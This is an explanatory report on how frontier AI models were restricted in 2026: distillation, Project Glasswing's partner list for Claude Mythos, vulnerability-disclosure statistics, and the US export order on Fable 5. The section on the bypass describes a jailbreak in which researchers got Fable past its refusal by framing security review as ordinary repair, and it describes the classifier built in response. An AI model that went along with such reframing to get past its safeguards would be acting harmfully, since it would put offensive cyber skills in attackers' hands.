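Restricting a model to vetted customers should make it harder to distil, and Anthropic reports no attempts against Mythos. However, Anthropic found that a model trained on another model's answers can gain dangerous cyber or biology skills even when those answers contain little about either subject, because general reasoning carries over. If so, filtering out cyber requests is not enough, because Fable, the public version, shares an underlying model with Mythos. Harmless-looking answers from Fable could give a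 rival's model some of the skills that Anthropic withholds by restricting Mythos.

Anthropic makes the stronger claim that the rapid advances of Chinese laboratories in general "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". It concludes that their progress does not prove that chip controls have failed. The laboratories' behaviour gives some support to the claim of dependence. They kept opening new accounts after bans and pursued new models within a day, which they would have been unlikely to do if the answers were of little use. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used the transcripts to help train three successive versions of its Qwen models.

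There is also good evidence of independent progress. DeepSeek's R1 paper describes training a model by giving it problems whose answers can be checked and rewarding it when it is right, at first without any examples of reasoning to copy. Other groups have since reproduced parts of the method. Harvested text is also a small share of what a model learns from. If an exchange averages 2,000 words, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February disclosure come to 300 million words, and even Alibaba's 151 million exchanges come to only about 300 billion words. Developers first train their models on trillions of words, which takes their own engineers, chips and data.

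A small amount of text can still matter a lot late in training. The same R1 paper reports that DeepSeek greatly improved several smaller models by training them on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning written by R1. Alibaba and Moonshot each collected far more exchanges than that from Claude. Distillation has therefore probably shortened the lag, especially in coding and in long tasks that use software tools, which the campaigns targeted. But nobody has published a comparison of the same Chinese model trained with and without the harvested material, which would show how much the lag has shortened.

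Anthropic's new defences may provide a rough substitute. If Anthropic's figures are right and distillation matters as much as the company claims, Chinese models trained mainly after September 2026 should fall further behind. If they keep pace, that would be weak evidence against the claim, since the Chinese laboratories still have their old transcripts and can buy answers from other developers.

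## Project Glasswing: a closed list of partners for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's ownership rule of 2025 excluded some customers and let everyone else sign up. But in April 2026 the company limited Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, to about 50 organisations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, explains that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that Anthropic did not yet have safeguards good enough to block its most dangerous answers. In the meantime, the company wanted the makers of important software to use the model to repair their own products.

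### What the model could do

Anthropic claimed that within a few weeks Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws that developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described three that the maintainers had already fixed. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times. In the Linux kernel, the model combined several flaws to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine. A minor flaw may be of little use to an attacker alone, but it becomes more dangerous if a model can combine it with others.

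The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model too. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes short exercises in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

AISI also built a simulated company network, called The Last Ones, where an attacker needs 32 steps to go from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts in May, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. This version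 also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which The Decoder notes no model had done before.

These networks were easier targets than most real ones, because nobody was defending them and the model wasn't penalised for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. The ability to attack weak networks still seems a good reason for caution, since many small organisations have them.

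Willison (2026) thought the restriction sounded necessary, but the security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. AISI's results don't resolve this disagreement, because they measure how well Mythos breaks into networks, not how well it searches a large body of source code. Anthropic conceded in May that many public models could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones, and that these models were worse at exploiting them. If so, the restriction mainly withheld the ability to turn flaws into attacks.

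### Who got access, and on what terms

Anthropic named eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also admitted more than 40 other, unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software. This closed list resembles the deny-by-default option in *Asymmetry by Design*.

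Anthropic expected partners to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, test compiled programs without seeing the source, secure their devices and simulate attacks on their own systems. Partners were to share with each other what they learned, as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. The company offered up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Partners could also reach the model through cloud companies, as AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) announced the same day.

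On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It looked for organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attacked (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware companies, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

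Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. It also thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best cyber tools. It had admitted about 200 organisations, and in October it began moving them into a larger verification programme with several tiers of access.

### Firms and countries left out

Partners could repair their products before attackers had a similar model. Several told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before, and one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times the usual number of patches. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so access may have given them an advantage over competitors that had only public models. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners.

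Organisations outside the list still benefit when Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw and they install the update. But Microsoft won't check the code that a payment company wrote for itself. Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reported in April that One97, Razorpay and Pine Labs wanted to test their own systems for this reason.

The first partners came from the United States and the United Kingdom, according to Outlook Business' *What is Anthropic's Mythos AI and What Does India's Access Mean?*. Nasscom, the Indian software industry's association, wrote to Anthropic asking it to include Indian companies because they maintain code used worldwide, The Tech Portal reports. This argument is strong if Anthropic chose partners for the damage that an attack on their code could do, since a company in Bengaluru that maintains software for foreign banks should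 then qualify as easily as one in California. The Indian government also took up the matter, and The Free Press Journal's *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access* describes talks with both Washington and Anthropic.

India got only part of what it wanted in June. The Free Press Journal reported that fewer than ten Indian organisations were admitted. They came from cybersecurity, telecoms, banking and finance, according to Myind's *India secures early access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors* (2026), and did not include the major IT services companies, to which Nasscom's argument about code used worldwide applies best. Anthropic could reply that most American companies were also excluded, and that each extra partner increases the risk of access leaking.

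The June group also included organisations in Japan, South Korea and eight European countries. The Bridge Chronicle's *India Gets Access to Anthropic's Mythos Model, Amid Rising Cybersecurity Demand*, citing the Financial Times, names Samsung, SWIFT (which carries payment messages between banks) and Euroclear (which settles securities trades). Giving SWIFT and Euroclear access helps protect many banks at once, but it doesn't help a bank check its own software.

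Financial regulators had reason to worry about Mythos even if their banks could use it. SEBI, India's securities regulator, set up a task force in May to study the risks from tools like Mythos, citing concerns about data confidentiality and the reliability of the tools' output. A bank that scans its code with Mythos sends that code to an American company's service and must then decide which of the reported flaws are real.

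### Unauthorised users from the first day

On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using Mythos Preview regularly without permission since the day it was announced. They belonged to a private Discord channel whose members look for information about unreleased AI models. According to The Next Web, they apparently guessed the model's web address from the way Anthropic names its other models. One member worked for an outside contractor, which also helped them get in (Fortune, 2026).

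The reports seem credible. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's environment. It had no evidence at the time that the access had affected Anthropic itself. However, the details come mainly from Bloomberg, and Anthropic's statement did not confirm all of them.

If the account is right, choosing partners carefully could not have prevented the incident, because the weak point was a supplier to Anthropic. A guessed address should not be enough to use a restricted model, so the contractor's environment probably allowed more access than its work required. Anthropic's monitoring also seems to have missed two weeks of regular use. The group reportedly used the hosted model, which Anthropic can cut off, and did not obtain its weights, so the consequences could have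 been worse. The organisations that joined in June had to meet security requirements first, though Anthropic did not present this as a response to the incident.

### What Anthropic and its partners found

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reported on 22 May that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. Outsiders can't check most of these numbers, because partners keep flaws secret until users have had time to update. Mozilla's result is the most informative, because it counts flaws that were fixed as well as found.

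Anthropic itself also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it publishes more about this work. Its disclosure ledger contains a hash for each finding it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a short code computed from the finding's description. It reveals nothing about the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the text hasn't changed.

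Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has compared this ledger with Anthropic's claims several times. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported his November counts. Some of its percentages are wrong or use a misleading base, so the percentages below are recalculated from the counts.

| Findings on 2 November 2026 | Number | Share of all candidates | Share of unique findings |
|---|---|---|---|
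| Candidates | 37,966 | 100% | – |
| Listed in the ledger | 7,349 | 19.4% | – |
| Unique and not withdrawn | 5,276 | 13.9% | 100% |
| Reported, not marked as fixed | 4,866 | 12.8% | 92.2% |
| Not yet reported | 193 | 0.5% | 3.7% |
| Marked as fixed | 217 | 0.6% | 4.1% |

Of all candidates, 0.57 percent have been fixed, though the magazine wrongly put the share below 0.5 percent. This share is a poor measure of the project because a candidate is only an unchecked crash or suspected flaw, and maintainers can't fix what nobody has reported to them. Of the findings that were reported, 4.3 percent are marked as fixed.

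Anthropic's (2026) dashboard for the same day gave a higher count, with 629 known fixes among 5,087 reported flaws, or 12.4 percent. Garrity had found a similar mismatch in September. His *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) counted 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard, and he suspected that Anthropic had not reviewed the ledger carefully. Some of the difference may come from a delay in updating the ledger.

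Neither count includes flaws that partners found in their own products. Mozilla alone fixed 271, more than the 217 in the ledger, so presenting the 217 as Glasswing's total result is misleading. The 217 measure how well Anthropic's scanning of open-source software has worked, where the results are weakest.

The quality of the findings is also in dispute. External security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates by November and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2 percent. Garrity questioned how this rate could be consistent with so many duplicates and withdrawals in the ledger. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) partly explains this, since the rate includes duplicates and real bugs that a maintainer won't fix. The rate therefore shows that the model rarely reports bugs that don't exist, but not that the bugs it reports are new or important.

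Claude also tends to overrate severity. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude put 91.5 percent in the top two severity categories, while the maintainers put 51.3 percent there. Still, some findings were very serious. One flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices, would have let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website.

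Garrity adds that attackers are exploiting almost none of the published flaws. This is weak evidence about the project's value, since the project aims to get flaws repaired before anyone exploits them.

### Why repairs fall behind

A reviewer has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. The maintainer, often a volunteer, then has to understand the problem and write a fix that doesn't break other people's programs. Users are protected only once they install the new version. Mythos Preview made the search for flaws much faster and can draft patches, but people still check the results.

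The backlogs of flaws awaiting review and repair have both grown. Anthropic said in October that it had more than 29,000 candidates and had manually reviewed only about 6,000, and blamed its limited "human capacity to validate these findings". By 2 November it had almost 38,000 candidates and had reviewed fewer than 6,400. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 1,596 reported flaws and 97 fixes on 22 May, which left about 1,500 without a known fix. By November, nearly 4,500 had no known fix. Delay also wastes work. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

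In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of fixes. Maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period before publication, some had fixed flaws without announcing it, and the influx of reports was overloading maintainers who were already overworked. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down. The 90-day period no longer explains the lack of fixes for the early reports. Even if all 629 fixes counted in November were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60 percent of those flaws would still lack a known fix, leaving aside any that Anthropic later removed as duplicates. Unannounced fixes may explain some of the gap, but the overload seems the most important reason.

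Companies with paid staff can work much faster on their own code. In three weeks, business customers fixed over 2,100 flaws using Claude Security, an Anthropic scanning product. They used Opus 4.7, a public model, so lack of access to Mythos did not hold them back. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced a $35 million fund for open-source projects.

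In October, Anthropic introduced OSS Scanner, which lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves. Anthropic had also sent thousands of unverified reports to maintainers who asked to receive everything at once. Both practices get around Anthropic's shortage of reviewers by leaving the checking to maintainers, and Garrity objects that Glasswing had promised to help them. The maintainers did volunteer, but they may not have known how much work it would be.

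### What happened at curl

The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program in phones, cars and servers, have tried both arrangements. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes the first in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). He signed a contract for access to Mythos Preview in the spring, waited for weeks, and then accepted when someone who already had access offered to scan curl for him. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team found that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a low-severity vulnerability.

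Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. He acknowledges that this makes curl a hard test for a new model, because the earlier tools had already found the easier bugs. Few projects have had so much scrutiny, so Mythos may well find more in a project that nobody has scanned before.

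In November, OSS Scanner sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the team's verdict on all of them, whereas the press reported an interim count. Five (11 percent) were vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 (80 percent) were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs at all. The fix proposed for the remaining one would have created the vulnerability that the report described. The number of vulnerabilities is somewhat lower because the team had recently become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability. Anthropic apparently doesn't say which model the scanner uses.

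Stenberg thinks the reports identify real problems well, but label them vulnerabilities far too readily and are much too long. Some of the suggested patches were almost right, but most fixes still took human work. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when he wrote. He thought it reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

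## The US export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic chose its own Glasswing partners, but by June 2026 the US government had begun to check its choices. Anthropic had given the administration a list of 111 organisations with early access to Mythos. *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China* (Kim, 2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that the administration considered export controls because some of these organisations seemed to have links to China. One was SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier. It had only seven employees in China, according to Tom's Hardware, but other companies in its parent group have large semiconductor and energy interests there. The White House asked Anthropic to end the carrier's access, and Anthropic did so at once. Officials did not need to threaten export controls, but they imposed them on Anthropic a few days later.

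### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was the first Mythos-class model available to the general public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Mythos 5 went only to Glasswing partners.

On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Fortune (2026) adds that Jassy was worried about the cyber capabilities of all developers' frontier models.

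Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report, quotes the letter as requiring a licence to export or transfer Fable 5 or Mythos 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary. He used an is-informed letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell a company that it needs a licence for specified exports, and which takes effect without public consultation. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Within hours, the company had switched off both models for all customers worldwide, though its older models stayed online.

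Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and Bloomberg published the letter the next day. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that co-founder Tom Brown was among the executives who met Lutnick, while chief executive Dario Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction.

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". The second letter came two weeks after the first, according to the dates in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced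 AI Models* (2026), although the same article describes the gap as one week. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back online the next day.

### Why everyone lost access

To obey the order and keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to know which of its users were foreign. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a "foreign person" is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, or any organisation incorporated outside the United States. This doesn't depend on location, so a French student in Boston is a foreign person and an American on holiday in Paris isn't. But Lutnick's wording also covered exports to any destination, so Anthropic might have needed a licence to serve the American in Paris too. It would have had to establish each user's citizenship, immigration status and location.

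Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Its 2025 ownership rule covered who controls a customer company, not the citizenship of that company's staff. Anthropic could demand identity documents when an account looked suspicious, but documents can mislead. For example, a permanent resident with a Brazilian passport is not a foreign person under the US export rules.

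Business customers made the problem harder, because Anthropic often has no contact with the person using the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists internal tools, sales platforms and autonomous agents that pass requests to a model through a company's account. Suppose an insurer in Ohio uses Fable to answer questions on its website. Anthropic sees one American customer, but the questions come from thousands of people whose nationality the insurer has never asked. Some of the insurer's programmers may also be contractors in Manila.

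The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees because of a rule on "deemed exports". If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residence. An Indian engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office would therefore have needed a licence to work on the model. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this requirement could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

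Anthropic could perhaps have kept a few customers who could prove that all their staff were American, but it had no time to find them and faced criminal penalties for mistakes. Lutnick's second letter approved whole organisations, including their foreign staff, so nobody had to sort individuals by nationality. In the meantime, HSF Kramer report, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. That data would help Anthropic check individual users if another such order came, but it wouldn't cover unidentified visitors to the insurer's website.

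### How dangerous the bypass was

The government's worry was serious because only Anthropic's safeguards keep Fable's users from the skills reserved for Mythos customers, and Amazon's researchers had got past part of them within days of the launch. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, gave the administration's account on X. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, he wrote that the government had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. He said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable. Officials also told Axios that Anthropic had failed to honour the president's ten-day-old executive order on AI and cybersecurity.

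Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gave a very different account on the night of the shutdown. It said the company had seen only a narrow technique that exposed a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. It also said the government had supplied only verbal evidence. The statement does not mention a request to repair or withdraw the model.

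Outside experts mostly discussed whether the finding was a failure of the safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported security expert Katie Moussouris's account that Fable had refused to review some code for security problems but did the work when the researchers presented it as ordinary repair. A model can't repair a flaw without finding it. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports her conclusion that any fix for this behavior would make the model less useful to defenders.

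Anthropic later tested whether other models could do what Fable had done through the bypass. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code that showed how to exploit a flaw, and Anthropic had not mentioned this code in its first statement. All eight models that Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

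These tests are good evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what the same technique might have produced from harder code, where Mythos is supposed to outperform the other models. Anthropic denies that the technique exposed any ability unique to Mythos, but outsiders can't check its denial or the government's claims without seeing the Amazon report.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said such assessments happen at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. Yet Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Both accounts can be true if Lutnick thought that even very strong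 safeguards were not enough for such a capable model. That view would be defensible, since Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unblock a wide range of cyber abilities at once.

But restricting foreigners was a poor response to that danger. If Anthropic had been able to apply the order as written, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a Canadian hospital lost it, and a foreign attacker could have used a stolen American account. Lutnick's best excuse is that he had no law designed for recalling an AI model. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concedes that without wider safety rules, private orders to single companies may be the only tool the department has.

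Some critics suspected that a grudge against Anthropic lay behind the order. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber skills, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had celebrated the order. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, describe the wider dispute, which began when Anthropic sought limits on the military use of Claude. In August a federal judge found that the Defense Department had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights by labelling the company a supply-chain risk under one statute, but in September an appeals court upheld a similar label under another. This does not prove that the Commerce Department shared the motive, and the department lifted its controls within three weeks.

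### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic trained a new safeguard classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Its classifiers have a safety margin, so they also block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic had already made this margin wider for Fable than for any earlier model, and it argues that Amazon's researchers got only requests within the margin past the safeguards, not the dangerous requests the margin is meant to protect against. The new classifier interrupts more ordinary coding and debugging than the old one, so Moussouris's prediction came at least partly true.

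Anthropic also proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work remains before a real attack, and how easily others can learn the technique. Amazon's discovery would score very low for added ability, on Anthropic's evidence, but high for ease of learning, at least once the press had described it. Anthropic's outline doesn't settle how to weigh one score against another, so a scale like this might not have prevented the quarrel in June, but it would at least have given the two sides the same criteria to argue about.

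Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Wingrove and Metz could not establish which steps had satisfied the government before the second letter.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

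According to Mayer Brown, the use of section 4817 was new because the department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The AI Diffusion Rule had covered only weights. The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, which Lutnick did not name. The section also requires consultation between agencies and public notice before the department identifies a technology as "emerging". In a letter of 18 June published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), four House members from both parties asked whether the department had taken these steps. Kessler later told Congress that is-informed letters don't necessarily go through the agency review that licence applications do. This doesn't explain how the department met the notice requirement in section 4817, even if it is true of letters under section 744.22.

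The order applied section 744.22 unusually broadly. Just Security describes the usual is-informed letter as one that stops a chip company from supplying particular customers in China. Mayer Brown accepts that a model with such offensive skills could attract foreign military intelligence, but knows of no precedent for using this section against every foreign person in every country. The government has a practical argument for extending the ban beyond China, because Chinese laboratories had been reaching Claude through other countries and a ban on China alone would have changed little. But the risk of diversion through countries such as Singapore hardly explains why the ban also covers foreigners working in the United States, such as a Canadian in Chicago.

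Both provisions also need an export, and it is doubtful whether a customer who sends a question to a model receives one. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that the government might want to control:

- The weights are the clearest case, because they are the technology itself. But they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect foreign employees and hardly any customers.
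- Certain answers, such as instructions for an attack, might count as information necessary to use cyber weapons, and they plainly do reach the customer. Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and named no kind of answer.
- Access to the running model is what the order actually cut off, and here the legal basis is weakest. BIS had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In 2016 it also explained that merely potential access to a technology does not "release" it.

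The government's best reply would probably be that selling a model's answers gives away part of the technology, because others can train their own models on them, a practice called distillation. Anthropic's own complaints about Chinese laboratories suggest as much. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing distillation to ordinary software. An engineer can laboriously reconstruct a program's readable source code from the version that a computer runs, yet under the export rules, giving that version to a foreigner in the United States isn't a deemed export. The comparison is fairly persuasive, especially since distillation recovers only some of the original model's skill and not the model itself. But laboratories that collected tens of millions of exchanges evidently found the method practical.

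Anthropic might also have pointed to an exception for software already in wide circulation. But it would be awkward to argue that hundreds of millions of people have received Fable while also arguing that people receive nothing when they use it.

Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on its face, but he wrote before Bloomberg had published the letter. Harvard Law Review, which had the text, found the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". The order seems easiest to defend as applied to foreign employees who handle the weights and hardest as applied to customers, who were nearly everyone it affected.

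Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly approach, in which BIS could identify the technical features that make a model dangerous and publish a temporary control on every model that has them. All developers would then know what the limit was.

### The customer's lawsuit

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, but its customer Legion LegalTech sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Legion is a US company that makes software for lawyers and has employees in Canada. It asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026). According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable, on which it had built its product, and argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act.

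Legion also argued that a model's answers are "informational materials", which are exempt under the emergency-powers law behind US economic sanctions. Lutnick hadn't relied on that law, so the argument would matter mainly if the government tried to use it instead.

The case, *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, has no reported ruling. The department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and US courts usually dismiss a challenge to an order that no longer exists unless the government seems likely to repeat it. Legion could argue that a repeat is likely, because Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary path in the president's executive order. No court has decided whether the June letter was lawful, so that threat is still largely credible.

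### Who kept access and who lost it

Several companies told Bloomberg that they still had Mythos Preview, the older version from April, after the shutdown. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* names two that confirmed it, Cisco and the industrial-security company Dragos. They probably kept access because Lutnick's letter named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Cisco has employees all over the world, so it could hardly have kept the preview if the order had covered it. The government thus left some existing users with a model that can break into weak networks, while it withdrew a public version with much stronger safeguards.

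Before the order, Anthropic had offered a place in Glasswing to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, but in early June an ENISA source told Agence Europe that its access "has not yet been confirmed". After the order, the two sides met to discuss how ENISA could get the promised access without breaching US rules (The Next Web, *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud*). Days later, Anthropic told ENISA that it would not get access. Some reports say ENISA lost access, but it seems never to have had it.

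The Next Web attributes this pattern, with American firms given access and a European agency left out, to the export rule. That may not be the full explanation, because if the order didn't cover Mythos Preview, Anthropic could legally have given that version to ENISA. Anthropic may have been promising Mythos 5 by then, or it may not have wanted to add a foreign agency during its negotiations with Lutnick. It has not explained its decision.

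Ending the controls did not restore the earlier situation either. Fable returned for users everywhere, but Mythos 5 returned at first only for the US organisations that the government had approved on 26 June. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on its other Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 about three months late, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. An insider told the press that the UK's AISI did not get it either.

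## Customers approved by the US government: GPT-5.6 Sol and after

Ten days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. OpenAI went through such a review later in June. For almost two weeks, only about 20 customers could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently because the government had approved them.

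### The executive order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop secret tests of models' cyber skills and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic intelligence, decides whether a model has reached that level after consulting other officials.

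A developer can ask for this decision while still working on a model. If the model counts as covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. All of this is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise a compulsory licence for new models.

Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners. News reports, such as AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), tend to describe them as a wait before public release. The order doesn't limit how long trusted partners can then have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

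The draft had allowed 90 days, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, but the industry argued that this would slow down its products. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that Trump also called off a first signing because he didn't want the government to hold back innovation.

Whether the review is voluntary in practice depends on what happens to a developer that declines. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) wondered whether officials would use early access to extract concessions, and pointed out that a secret threshold lets them widen or narrow the review without telling anyone. HSF Kramer sees the threat of sudden export controls as a strong reason to take part. But taking part did not protect Anthropic, which had shown the government its new models before their release. Anthropic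 released them a week after Trump signed the order, so a full 30-day review starting on the day of the signing could not have finished before the release.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that a voluntary scheme may miss models if a major developer stays out or the agencies define "covered" too narrowly. A review can also be too short to find the danger.

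### A framework that nobody outside can read

The agencies met their deadline. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that industry partners would discuss it at a meeting the next day, but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start to use it.

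The review framework was still unpublished on 10 September, and it does not seem to have appeared since. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or say that one took place. A coalition of groups from the left and the right asked for publication. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview it gave to industry. If so, the large companies can prepare for a review, while their smaller competitors have to guess what it will involve.

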